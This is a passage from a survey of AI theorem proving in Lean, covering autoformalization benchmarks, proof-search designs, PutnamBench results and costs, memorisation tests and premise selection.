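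Research mathematics is harder to translate, partly because a statement often depends on definitions made a few pages earlier. Poiroux and colleagues collected 619 statements from six research-level Lean projects into a benchmark called RLM25. Given only the English statement, GPT-4o scored 1.5% on BEq+. This score is a poor measure of its grasp of the mathematics, since the input did not include the names the project used for its definitions. With the preceding part of the Lean file added, minus the proofs, GPT-4o scored 24.6%, and choosing among 50 samples raised this to 31.6%.

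*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level problems. Each problem has several "shadows" instead of a single reference. These are related statements that a language model drafts and experts review. A translation gets full credit if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. The best agent's translations compiled for 61.8% of the problems (about 110) but passed this test of meaning for only 11.2% (about 20).

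Jana and colleagues' benchmark, LoCoBench, has 771 test items, none of which has a public Lean version. Most come from the library of another proof assistant, Mizar, and the rest from a logic textbook. A system has to translate each theorem together with its proof. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got the meaning right for 41.9% of the items, and for 79.8% when it could also use the team's system, AIProver. AIProver on its own, with an open model, reached 36.7%.

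The gap between 11.2% and 79.8% doesn't measure progress, because the problems, agents and graders were all different. In the LoCoBench figures, a problem also counts as a success if any of four attempts is right. The kernel can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a translation is, so a mathematician with four versions that all compile still has to read them to find the right one.

### Subjects without definitions

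ProofNet avoided subjects that Mathlib covered poorly, so a translator has to find the right definitions but rarely has to write new ones. *MathAtlas* (2026) criticizes benchmarks in general for testing theorem statements and ignoring definitions.

If a library had no definition of a graph, a network of points and edges, whoever added one would have to decide whether an edge may join a point to itself and whether two points may share several edges. Either answer to each question is reasonable, but the answers affect which theorems are true. For example, a graph with n points has at most n(n − 1)/2 edges only if the definition forbids both. A bad definition can also go unnoticed. If no object satisfies it, any statement about all such objects is trivially true, as it would be with contradictory assumptions.

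A correct definition may still be awkward to use. Gusakov (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, describes structuring definitions as the hardest part of formalising a theory. Mathlib's contributors often choose a definition through long trial and error, proving standard theorems from each candidate and discarding the unwieldy ones. Testing a single statement cannot show whether a definition would be kept after this process.

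Equivalence tests also have difficulty here. If the reference and the translation define graphs differently, the proof must first construct a graph of one kind from a graph of the other. Li and colleagues found that their search misses many correct pairs whose proofs need a new object of this sort, and that almost nine times as much computing time added at most three pairs.

Agents also seem to have difficulty with definitions. Li and colleagues cite an expert review of one agent's formalisation, which found the agent worse at choosing definitions than at completing proofs. Some new benchmarks go beyond Mathlib but have people write the definitions. Experts with doctorates wrote the theorems for the 341 tasks of *AutoformBench* (2026) and the definitions needed to state them, so the AI system only has to supply proofs.

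*Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) tests definitions directly by giving an agent a textbook chapter whose central objects are missing from Mathlib. The agent has to define them, and later statements in the chapter depend on its definitions. The chapters cover subjects close to what Mathlib already defines, and they were edited beforehand to separate each definition from any claims mixed into it and to add missing edge cases and hypotheses. An agent working from an ordinary textbook or a new research paper would have to do that editing itself.

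## Searching for a proof of a given statement

Given a formal statement, a prover must find a proof. The four main methods are building the proof one tactic at a time, writing it all at once, splitting the goal into lemmas, and repeatedly revising a draft in response to Lean's errors. Many systems combine them.

Problem B1 from the 1988 Putnam, which asks for positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1, is short enough to show how they differ. GPT-4o's choice of x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 works because the right side equals (x + 1)(y + 1) when z is 1. Here is a shortened version of the GPT-4o proof that Tsoukalas and colleagues show on their project page:

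```lean
theorem putnam_1988_b1 (a b : ℤ) (ha : 2 ≤ a) (hb : 2 ≤ b) :
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      a * b = x * y + y * z + x * z + 1 := by
  use a - 1, b - 1, 1
  refine ⟨by linarith, by linarith, by norm_num, ?_⟩
  ring
```

The `use` line supplies the three numbers and is the only line that takes any thought. The next line checks that they are positive, mostly with the linear-inequality tactic `linarith`, and `ring` proves the equation.

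### One tactic at a time

A tree search starts with the formal statement as its first goal. A language model generates several tactics for that goal. The search program runs each tactic in Lean, discards those that cause errors, and records the new goal that each of the others leaves. It then picks one of the recorded goals, using a score for how promising each one looks, and prompts the model for more tactics. Once a branch has no goals left, the tactics along it form the proof.

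For B1, the suggestions might include `linarith`, `use 1, 1, 1` and `use a - 1, b - 1, 1`. Lean rejects `linarith`, which can't choose values for x, y and z, and accepts the other two. But after `use 1, 1, 1`, the prover has to show that ab = 4, which is false if a and b are both 3. Lean gives no warning, because it checks only that the step is legal. If the score favors this branch, the search can waste its whole budget there.

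The number of branches also grows quickly. GPT-4o's original proof of B1 has nine tactics. With eight suggestions at every goal, there are 8⁹ sequences of that length, or about 134 million, and most Putnam proofs are much longer. Tree search can still prove many statements if it has a good score for choosing which branches to explore. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as perhaps the most prominent tree-search prover and reports that it solves 56% of PutnamBench.

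### A whole proof at once

A whole-proof prover receives the same statement but writes the entire proof before Lean checks any of it. If the proof fails, the prover discards it and writes a new one. GPT-4o found its proof of B1 this way in 2024. It had ten attempts at each problem and solved only B1 in Lean.

Writing the whole proof at once lets the model plan ahead. For example, it can choose the numbers a − 1, b − 1 and 1 because they turn the last goal into an identity that `ring` can prove. But a single bad line makes the whole proof fail. If a model gets each line right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 63% chance of writing nine correct lines in a row but only a 0.6% chance of writing a hundred.

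Requena and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 make 50 independent attempts to prove each of 100 PutnamBench problems. The extra attempts helped mainly on the easier problems, and the model hardly ever proved the most difficult ones.

### Splitting the goal into lemmas

B1 is too short to need lemmas. Problem B2 from 2023, about the smallest number of 1s in the binary form of a positive multiple of 2023, is a better example. If the prover already has the answer, 3, it might begin with this plan:

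```lean
lemma at_least_three (n : ℕ) (hn : n > 0) :
    3 ≤ (Nat.digits 2 (2023 * n)).sum := by sorry

lemma three_occurs :
    ∃ n > 0, (Nat.digits 2 (2023 * n)).sum = 3 := by sorry
```

Together the two lemmas imply the theorem, and Lean can confirm this before either lemma is proved. The prover then works on each lemma separately. For `three_occurs`, it has to find one suitable multiple, such as 2³⁴¹ + 2¹³⁶ + 1, and check it. For `at_least_three`, it needs further lemmas about the remainders that powers of 2 leave when divided by 7. It also has to prove that a number with exactly two 1s in binary is the sum of two powers of 2, which a contestant would take for granted.

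In outline, the Hilbert prover from Apple and the University of California San Diego first tries to prove the goal directly. If that fails, it writes a sketch, has Lean check that the parts fit together, and tries to prove each part. If it can't prove a part, it splits that part again. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes a prover that plans more of the proof in advance, with a "blueprint" that shows which lemmas depend on which. The blueprint can be based directly on the formal statement or on a proof in ordinary language written by another model.

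A plan can fail because one of its lemmas is false. If the prover left out the condition `n > 0` in `at_least_three`, the lemma would be false for n = 0, since zero has no 1s in binary. Lean would still accept the plan, because `sorry` can stand in for any proof, and the prover might use the rest of its budget trying to prove the false lemma. A lemma can also be true but as hard to prove as the original theorem, so that splitting the theorem hasn't made it easier.

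### A loop around Lean's errors

An agent loop starts from the formal statement and a draft proof, then repairs the draft. Suppose the prover tries `use a, b, 1` for B1. Then `ring` fails, because the right side of the equation is too large by a + b + 1. The loop gives the model the failed equation, so the model can reduce x and y by 1, whereas a whole-proof prover would start again without this information.

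*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple loop of this kind. The model edits a Lean file, and after each edit Lean compiles it and returns the errors and open goals. The model can also search Mathlib or test a few lines separately. When it submits the file, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. If the proof fails, another call to a language model condenses the work so far into notes, and the loop continues from the current file. The loop stops when the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

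Requena and colleagues built a prover, AxProverBase, one component at a time to see which helped most. Letting the model revise its proof using Lean's error messages brought the largest gain. Giving it notes from earlier attempts brought the second largest, and tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped less.

A model working in a loop can get stuck repeating itself. Moalla and colleagues gave Claude Code their Lean tools, and on one algebra problem it submitted the same file 170 times. Notes can prevent this, but a model that writes them too often solves fewer problems, because it keeps losing the details of what it was doing. On a sample of 100 PutnamBench problems, h1 solved 50 when it wrote notes after every turn, 72 when it wrote them every ten turns, and 60 every 200 turns.

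Small design choices can matter as much as the model. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each failure, while h1 edits only the lines that need changing. Both used Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of $20 per problem, and AxProverBase solved 18 of the 100 problems while h1 solved 69. On Problem B4 from 1972, AxProverBase spent its $20 on 287 failed compilations, 175 of which failed because of errors in the lines that load libraries. h1, which always starts with Mathlib loaded, solved the problem for 15 cents.

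A good loop may also make it unnecessary to force a prover to split its goals. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect had solved 597 at $1.47, with up to four attempts per problem and ordinary-language proofs as a guide. The simple loop therefore solved about as many problems as the more elaborate system. The model in h1 can still introduce lemmas, but the loop doesn't prescribe when.

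### Scores since 2021

The first miniF2F baseline in Lean was GPT-f, a tree-search prover from OpenAI. In 2021 it solved 24.6% of the test problems with one attempt at each, counting a whole tree search as one attempt. In 2025, Ospanov and colleagues tested newer provers on the original test set with 32 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved 50.0% and Goedel-V2 82.0%. Provers now routinely exceed 99% on corrected versions. Moalla and colleagues left miniF2F out of their tests because modern models "essentially saturate" it.

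Progress on ProofNet is harder to follow. Wizwand collects published scores, and the best ProofNet result on its *theorem proving* page is 47.3% (88 of the 186 test problems), for LongCat-Flash-Prover with 32 attempts. Its *formal theorem proving* page lists an older score of 25.8% (48 problems) for a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5.

The 47.3% probably understates what provers can do now, because researchers have largely moved on to other benchmarks. Moalla and colleagues, for example, tested newer models on several sets of problems, but not on ProofNet. The highest possible score is also unclear, because Poiroux and colleagues found errors in nearly a third of ProofNet's Lean 4 statements, and some of the faulty statements may be impossible to prove.

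PutnamBench has the clearest history:

| Date | Prover | Lean problems solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 of 640 | 10 attempts |
| 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 1,840 attempts |
| November 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | Up to $100 |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | Measured in computing hardware |
| December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | Up to $300 more on unsolved problems |
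| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | Up to $1,000 more on unsolved problems |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | Up to $500 more on unsolved problems |

The perfect score the company reported also appears on the PutnamBench leaderboard. Moalla and colleagues used a copy from August 27, 2026, two days after Aleph finished, that shows 672 solved problems for both Aleph and Humanfia, a simple agent loop.

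Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench* page lists budgets in different units: Nvidia H20 chips for Seed-Prover 1.5, Google's TPU chips for AlphaProof and attempts for Hilbert. Percentages can also be hard to compare, because the problem set has grown. Seed-Prover solved 580 of 660 problems, or 87.9%. The leaderboard later listed it at 581 of 672, or 86.5%, a lower percentage despite one more solved problem, because the organizers had added twelve problems from the 2025 exam.

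Specialized provers set most of these records, but general-purpose models improved at least as quickly. *The Three Horsemen* (Patel, 2025) tested ordinary coding agents with little more than an instruction to replace `sorry` with a valid proof and compile the file. The best setup found 213 proofs, about a third of the benchmark. In 2026, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 solved 670 problems in h1.

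### What Aleph's perfect score cost

Logical Intelligence has published little about how Aleph works, but it reports detailed figures for its runs. Its December and January reports cover the second and third runs. The figures in this table for the first run and the final four problems follow from the company's totals.

| Run | New problems solved | Average cost | Average time | Lemmas and theorems per proof |
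|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, $100 limit | 500 | $23 | About 2 h 50 min | 15 |
| Second, $300 limit | 137 | $168 | 13 h 34 min | 26 |
| Third, $1,000 limit | 31 | $349 | 25 h 56 min | 33 |
| Last, $500 limit | 4 | $1,084 | Not reported | Not reported |

Logical Intelligence reports an average cost of $73.98 per problem across the whole benchmark, with a range from nine cents to $1,468.74. The 500 problems from the first run cost about $11,700, and the other 172 cost about $38,000, including failed attempts at them in earlier runs. The last quarter of the benchmark therefore took more than three-quarters of the money, which a score of 100% doesn't show.

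The true total was somewhat higher, because the company left out attempts at 28 problems from before their statements were corrected. It also switched to more expensive models for the second run, so both the choice of models and the difficulty of the problems contributed to the rise in cost after the first run.

Later provers solved the same problems for less money. Moalla and colleagues report that h1 with GPT-5.5 solved 670 problems in one run each, at an average of $9.17 per problem including the two failures. With eight more attempts at each of those two, one of which had since received a corrected statement, it completed the set at an estimated $17.86 per problem, about a quarter of Aleph's cost. But Aleph had solved its first 668 problems by January 2026, with older models, and the two teams calculated costs differently. The price of a perfect score fell quickly, but these figures don't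 establish which design is better.

### Ideas and bookkeeping

Aleph's proofs average 924 lines and contain about 18 lemmas and theorems. That count seems to include the main theorem, since the minimum for any proof is one, so there are about 17 lemmas per proof. PutnamBench supplies only the main theorem, so Aleph had to come up with the statement of every lemma as well as its proof. This is evidence that it can find useful intermediate steps.

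The lemma count is weaker evidence of mathematical invention, because many lemmas are bookkeeping but add as much to the count as a key idea does. In the 2023 problem about binary digits, the main insight is to look at remainders after division by 7, while the lemma about numbers with exactly two 1s is there only because Lean requires a proof of something a reader would accept at once.

Some problems are easy for people but painstaking in Lean, because calculus that a student does in a few lines takes much longer to formalize. Axiom (2026), the company behind AxiomProver, gives the example of Problem A2 from the 2025 Putnam, which asks for the best constants a and b such that ax(π − x) ≤ sin x ≤ bx(π − x) for x between 0 and π. Axiom reports that AxiomProver's solution has 556 lines and 26 theorems. That is fewer lines than Aleph's average but more theorems, even though A2 was one of the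 more approachable problems on the exam.

Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, or about 141 times for every lemma or theorem in the finished proofs. That figure rose to about 166 in the second run and 199 in the third, so harder problems took more checking per lemma as well as more lemmas. The lemmas may have been harder, or Aleph may have discarded more of them along the way. The totals don't show which, because they count only the lemmas in successful proofs.

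Researchers could measure invention more directly by asking mathematicians to mark which lemmas contain the main ideas of a proof and which are there only so that Lean accepts it. They could also examine the prover's abandoned plans, because a prover that finds the right lemma on its second try has shown more insight than one that finds it after hundreds of failures, even if both produce the same file.

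### What a solved contest problem shows

A prover that solves a Putnam problem has found a complete proof of a precise claim. It may have had to construct an object, as in B1, or find a quantity that makes the problem manageable, such as the remainders in B2. It also had to handle every special case and recover from its mistakes. In 2024, almost no AI system had these abilities to the degree that PutnamBench requires.

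The prover didn't have to find a proof quickly, and the proof didn't have to be elegant. Putnam contestants have an average of half an hour per problem, while Aleph took an average of more than six hours. Its longest proof has 7,598 lines. In one test by Moalla and colleagues, a prover needed 1,123 rounds of notes and revision before the checker accepted its proof of Problem B3 from 1992.

The prover also did not have to decide whether the statement was true. Contest problems are known to have a solution that a good student can find with undergraduate mathematics. A research conjecture may be false, and then no search will find a proof. For open problems, Moalla and colleagues therefore let h1 submit a disproof instead. Several of its disproofs revealed faulty formal statements, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis.

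Contest problems also don't call for new definitions or theories. The setters choose problems that contestants can solve in the exam room without looking anything up. A prover may need lemmas that Mathlib lacks, but it can usually prove them from material already there. Contests are therefore a good test of reasoning over tens or hundreds of steps, but they leave out much of what mathematicians do when a problem takes months.

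### When several provers score 100%

Once several provers solve every problem in a benchmark, their scores can't rank them, but cost and speed might. By October 29, 2026, four systems had solved all 100 problems in Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a private set drawn from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics.

| System | Cost per problem | Tokens per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
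| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.56 | 420,000 | 5 min 48 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.96 | 262,000 | 5 min 51 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $2.70 | 298,000 | 7 min 58 s |
| Aleph | $9.35 | Not reported | 18 min 28 s |

Sonnet is the cheapest of the four, but it used 60% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than Opus, which cost more because its price per token is higher. A mathematician choosing a prover cares about the cost in dollars, but that cost depends on the company's prices as well as the efficiency of the search. If the prices change, the ranking could change too, even if both models prove theorems the same way as before.

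Aleph's figures are not fully comparable with the others. Its cost is the price Logical Intelligence charged, and it ran on the company's own system, where it could write separate lemmas. The three Claude models had 40 turns per problem and had to fit any intermediate results into a single proof.

Even a difference in score may be due to budget. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 99 problems at 23 cents each, less than half of Sonnet's cost, and ranks fifth because it missed one problem. Aleph also solved 99 when Vals AI first ran it, with a limit of $75 per problem. Vals AI retried the remaining problem, in algebraic geometry, three times at that limit, and Aleph failed each time. With a limit of $500, Aleph solved it for $113.

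A low score doesn't necessarily reflect weak mathematics. DeepSeek V4, at the bottom of the table, scored 16% even though nearly every proof it submitted was correct, because on most problems it used all 40 of its turns without submitting anything.

Which prover is cheapest can also depend on how many problems one wants to solve. On the 100-problem PutnamBench sample, Moalla and colleagues found that Leanstral 1.5, a small open model, was cheapest for solving up to 72 problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheapest beyond that. Cost also depended on how long the model reasoned. Gemini solved 89 problems at $20.63 each when it reasoned briefly before each step, and 99 at $5.34 each when it reasoned at length. The longer reasoning was cheaper because the model made far fewer failed attempts.

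Speed is even harder to compare, because a company can shorten the wait by running many searches at once. On the 2025 Putnam, Numina-Lean-Agent solved all twelve problems in less total time than h1 did with GPT-5.2, but it had a much larger budget than h1 needed.

A perfect score on a small sample is even less informative. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that Theo, a system for formalizing research papers, solved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 89%, which would leave more than 70 problems unsolved on the full benchmark.

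For these reasons, saturated benchmarks are most useful for tightly controlled comparisons, such as between two versions of the same loop using the same model. Harder benchmarks can still distinguish provers by what they can prove at all. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved 90 of the 100 advanced algebra problems in FATE-X, but proved only 14 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, which are at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam.

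## Memorised solutions and tests on new problems

A proof checker gives a model the same credit for reproducing a proof from its training text as for finding one itself. For example, GPT-4o solved Problem B1 from the 1988 Putnam in 2024. If the model's training text contained only the problem, the model would still have to solve it. If the text also contained a written solution, the model might reproduce the key choice, x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, and would only have to express it in Lean. If the text contained the PutnamBench paper by Tsoukalas and colleagues, which includes a complete Lean proof of B1, the model could copy that proof.

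The PutnamBench team tried to rule out memorisation of formal proofs, but not of ordinary written solutions. Before releasing the benchmark, they searched public collections of formal mathematics and found no proofs of Putnam problems. They argued that a model could not have memorised proofs that nobody had written. They acknowledged that training on ordinary solutions, which are widely available, could still help indirectly.

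Even some of the formal proofs are now public. PutnamBench now includes the 12 problems from the 2025 exam, and Axiom and Google have published Lean proofs of them. miniF2F is more exposed, because Ospanov and colleagues released their corrected version with a proof of every statement.

How much a written solution helps depends on the prover. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 attempts at each of 60 olympiad-style problems. It solved 20% of the easier half and 3.3% of the harder half from the Lean statement alone. Adding a correct informal proof changed neither percentage, so its main difficulty was writing Lean. But today's provers can repair bad Lean code in an agent loop, so a remembered argument probably helps them more than it helps a model that has to write the whole proof at once.

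### Changing a known problem

One way to detect memorisation is to change a problem so that the remembered solution no longer fits. An early example, *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025), collected 522 Putnam problems in ordinary language and graded only the final answers. It also included programs that generate variations of 100 of the problems. The programs rename variables and rephrase the text in all 100, and also change the numbers in 37.

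One problem from 2011, for instance, is to count the points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 that cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. One variation raises the limit to 4680, which changes the answer to 23,398. Both answers equal 5N − 2, where N is the limit. A model that has memorised only the number 10,053 will get the variation wrong, but one that has memorised the argument can repeat it with the new limit.

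Most of the models scored lower on the variations. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 36%. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model tested, the paper reports a relative drop of 46.8% in the abstract but 17% in the results. Gulati and colleagues also simulated contamination by training a model on the original problems. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the originals, but only from 12% to 33% on the variations. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to the variations, but most did not.

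Those models are now old, and none had to write a formal proof. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, applied a similar test to Lean provers. They had a language model write five altered versions of each miniF2F test problem and kept the two that differed most. All five provers they tested did worse on the altered set. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 88.1% to 83.6%. The larger Pythagoras-Prover fell slightly more, from 89.8% to 85.0%, even though its training had included similar alterations.

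These losses may not be due to memorisation. Some alterations generalise the original theorem, which can make it harder to prove. The team checked that the new statements were well formed, but a well-formed statement can still be false and therefore impossible to prove.

Rewording by experts reduces that risk but doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, had mathematicians reword 30 problems. One original concerns all the weighted averages of three points, and its reworded version concerns the smallest convex set containing them. Both describe the same triangle, but a prover working on the second version also has to recall or prove that equivalence. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six originals whose reworded versions it failed, and it solved no reworded version whose original it failed. Many of the other models had four cases in one direction and two in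 the other, which is weak evidence on its own.

### Renaming the whole subject

A different test leaves the mathematics alone and changes the names. The Natural Number Game teaches Lean by having players build up arithmetic from a few axioms. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, replaced the names of its definitions, operations and theorems with random strings. The first line below is a theorem from the game, and the second shows what a renamed version might look like:

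```lean
theorem zero_add (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n
theorem vq3 (n : Zk) : hW rP n = n
```

The prover still receives the definitions and all the earlier theorems, under their new names. But it can no longer copy a memorised proof, because a step that cites `add_succ` will fail if no theorem has that name. The new name `hW` also gives no hint that the operation is addition.

Li tested five models on 68 problems at six levels of scrambling, asking for each proof five times. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li classes as general models, lost accuracy. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 showed no statistically significant loss, but all five models took longer to answer.

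Word-for-word recall does not easily explain the reasoning models' results. GPT-5 may still have lost some accuracy, since its result was not far from the usual threshold for statistical significance. Li also notes that a model could recognise ordinary arithmetic from its structure, although no model's output included any mention of this. The problems are much easier than Putnam problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a prover could handle an unfamiliar area of advanced mathematics.

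### The Putnam exam of December 2025

A new exam has no published solutions yet, so using one avoids the difficulty of altering old problems. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor sent the company the problems from each session of the Putnam on December 6, 2025, after that session had begun. Its system, AxiomProver, solved eight of the 12 before the exam ended and the other four (A5, A6, B4 and B6) in the following days. The median score among human contestants was 2 out of 120, and the top score was 110.

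Other teams tried the same problems later:

| System | Problems solved | Date of report | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | 8, then all 12 | December 2025 | 8 during the exam, 4 in the following days |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | December 2025 | Within 9 hours |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | January 2026 | Different budgets for different problems |
| LEAP | 12 | June 2026 | Two runs per problem |
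| Aristotle | 9 | June 2026 | Two runs per problem |
| Hilbert | 4 | June 2026 | Two runs per problem |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 0 | June 2026 | 128 attempts per problem |

ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 missed only one problem on the 2025 Putnam exam, A5, which concerns permutations whose neighbouring entries rise and fall in a given pattern. *Seed-Prover 1.5* says that the exam offered "no chances of data leakage". The prover's search tool covered a fixed version of Mathlib, so it could not look up solutions online. ByteDance announced the result on December 19, leaving little time for solutions to enter the training data. But outsiders can't repeat the test, because the company has not released the model. One of its researchers confirmed this in *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*, a discussion started by Zheng (2025).

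*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Code, with tools for running Lean and searching its libraries. Its results raise the separate question of whether people adjusted the system after seeing the problems. Budgets differed between problems, and the team described a special method for problem A5, in which a separate agent worked on part of the proof.

In the discussion started by Liu (2026), *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, Joseph Myers asked whether the team had fixed the system and its settings before the exam, chosen the settings after seeing the problems but run the agent only once, or changed the settings repeatedly after watching attempts fail. He would call the first a genuine AI solution and the last something closer to a collaboration between people and AI.

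He is concerned that people can pass on information about a problem even if the model has never seen it. For example, if they know that A5 needs to be split into parts, they can choose a setup that splits it. Junqi Liu, a member of the team, replied that the team had calculated the budgets after the proofs were finished, and that the agent had decided by itself to split A5. That answers the two points, but Liu didn't say whether there had been earlier failed runs or when the team had finalised the prompts. The same uncertainty applies to AxiomProver's last four proofs. Axiom describes them as autonomous, but its developers had time to change the system after the exam.

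### LEAP

Google's researchers reported on LEAP in June 2026, when the exam was six months old and Axiom's Lean proofs had been public since January. LEAP uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, and the researchers gave it only the Lean statements.

Like Hilbert, LEAP splits a theorem into lemmas when a direct proof fails. A language model then judges whether the lemmas are easier. LEAP stores the accepted lemmas in a shared graph, so a lemma proved for one plan can be used in others.

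The judge is useful because Lean will accept a plan that makes no progress. In one failed attempt at A5, LEAP replaced some terms with their definitions, then reversed the step and returned to the original goal. LEAP needed two runs to solve A5 with the judge and failed in all eight runs without it. On the harder half of the 60 olympiad-style problems, LEAP solved 56.7% with the shared graph and 40.0% without it.

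Gemini on its own solved none of the Putnam problems in 128 attempts at each. If it had memorised Axiom's proofs, it would probably have reproduced at least one, since the shortest has only 340 lines. LEAP is therefore unlikely to have succeeded by copying them. Gemini may still have seen informal solutions, which would be more useful inside LEAP because LEAP can turn an argument into Lean over many steps.

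Kung and colleagues also compare the total time each system reported for the 12 problems: 822 minutes for LEAP, 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent. These totals may not be comparable, because Axiom Math's figures may add up the time of several agents working in parallel. Axiom Math lists 270 minutes for B1 and 354 for B5, yet it counts both as solved during the exam, although the session in which students received them lasted only three hours.

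### New problems, familiar methods

AxiomProver produced eight proofs during the exam, before any solutions had been published, so they are the best evidence here against plain recall. A new problem can still have a familiar kind of solution, as A3 shows. Alice and Bob start with a string of n zeros. They take turns adding 1 to a digit or subtracting 1 from it, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, and they may never repeat a string. Alice goes first, and a player who can't move loses.

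Bob can always win by pairing the strings. Each string other than all zeros has a partner, formed by changing its first non-zero digit from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. Whenever Alice moves to a new string, Bob moves to its partner. The partner must be unused, because before Alice's move the players had used only the starting string and complete pairs. Bob always has a move, so Alice eventually runs out.

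Pairing is a standard method in contest mathematics. A model could have learned it from many older games without seeing this one, much as a student does in training. It would still have to find the right pairs and prove that the strategy works. Doing so takes real mathematical ability, but that ability may not carry over to subjects where the model has seen few similar arguments.

AxiomProver's solution to A4 suggests that it can also find less obvious approaches. The problem asks how small 2025 matrices can be if, arranged in a circle, each commutes only with its two neighbours. Two matrices commute if their product is the same in either order. Axiom's mathematicians had found constructions only for small cases. AxiomProver recast the problem as finding 2025 directions in three-dimensional space, with only neighbouring directions at right angles. The solution was new to the people at Axiom,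 but it may still have been close to something in the training data.

Comparing scores on old and new contests gives another rough check for memorisation. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved about 88% of PutnamBench and 92% of the 2025 Putnam exam, although it had up to four times as much computing power per problem on the exam. According to *Seed-Prover* (2025), the system's predecessor solved 78% of 155 past IMO problems and five of the six from 2025. Neither system's score dropped on the newer contest, as it should have if the system had relied mainly on memorised solutions.

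However, the samples are small. At the 95% confidence level, a perfect score on 12 problems is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% on problems of the same kind.

### Keeping a test fresh

Vals AI keeps the ProofBench problems private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means outsiders can't repeat the test or inspect the formal statements. That is a serious loss, because readers and provers have found many errors in public benchmarks. The problems are also hard to keep private, because testing a company's model usually means sending them to its servers. Gulati and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect unpublished problems to stay inaccessible.

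Adding new problems on a schedule lets a benchmark keep its statements public, so anyone can inspect them. The Putnam provides 12 problems every December, and at the PutnamBench team's original pace, writing and checking Lean statements for all 12 would take about seven hours. But a prover tested a year later may have trained on the solutions, so its score can't be fairly compared with earlier ones. Testing old and new provers on the next exam would be fairer, but the old ones may no longer be available. Exams also vary in difficulty, so a higher score than the year before may just mean that the problems were easier.

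Automatically generated variations could provide more problems with less work, and anyone with the program and its settings could reproduce them. In a formal benchmark, though, changing a number can make the theorem false, so someone has to work out the new answer and check the statement.

Outsiders can recheck published proofs, such as AxiomProver's, but not the conditions of the test. To make those conditions checkable, a team could record the model, prompts and budget before an exam, then publish every run afterwards, including the failures.

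## Finding the right lemma in a fixed library

A new contest exam tests whether a prover can solve unfamiliar problems, but those problems seldom require finding an obscure theorem in the library. More advanced mathematics often does, because one of Mathlib's 270,000 theorems may replace a long argument, and a prover that can't find that theorem has to prove it again.

### Ranking a library's results

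Premise selection is the task of choosing the results in a library that will help prove a goal. A premise selector scores every available definition and theorem for that goal and ranks them. A good selector puts the premises used in some proof of the goal at or near the top.

*LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that records which premises each step of a Lean proof cites. The paper's copy of Mathlib had 130,262 possible premises. A proof can cite only premises from earlier in the same file or from imported files, which left an average of 33,160 for each theorem.

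The usual measure of a selector is recall@k, the share of the recorded proof's premises that appear among the first k results:

recall@k = (premises of the recorded proof in the top k) / (all premises of the recorded proof)

One of Yang and colleagues' examples is the theorem that gcd(n, n) = n, where gcd stands for the greatest common divisor. Lean's definition follows Euclid's method: gcd(0, n) is n, and for any other m, gcd(m, n) equals gcd(n mod m, m). The recorded proof uses this definition to turn gcd(n, n) into gcd(n mod n, n), and then cites two theorems, `mod_self` and `gcd_zero_left`. Suppose a selector ranks the library's theorems like this:

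| Rank | Theorem | Meaning | In the recorded proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `gcd_comm` | gcd(m, n) = gcd(n, m) | No |
| 2 | `mod_self` | n mod n = 0 | Yes |
| 3 | `gcd_eq_left` | gcd(m, n) = m if m divides n | No |
| 4 | `gcd_zero_left` | gcd(0, n) = n | Yes |
| 5 | `dvd_refl` | n divides n | No |

Recall@1 is zero, because the first result isn't in the recorded proof. Recall@2 and recall@3 are both 50%, and recall@4 is 100%.

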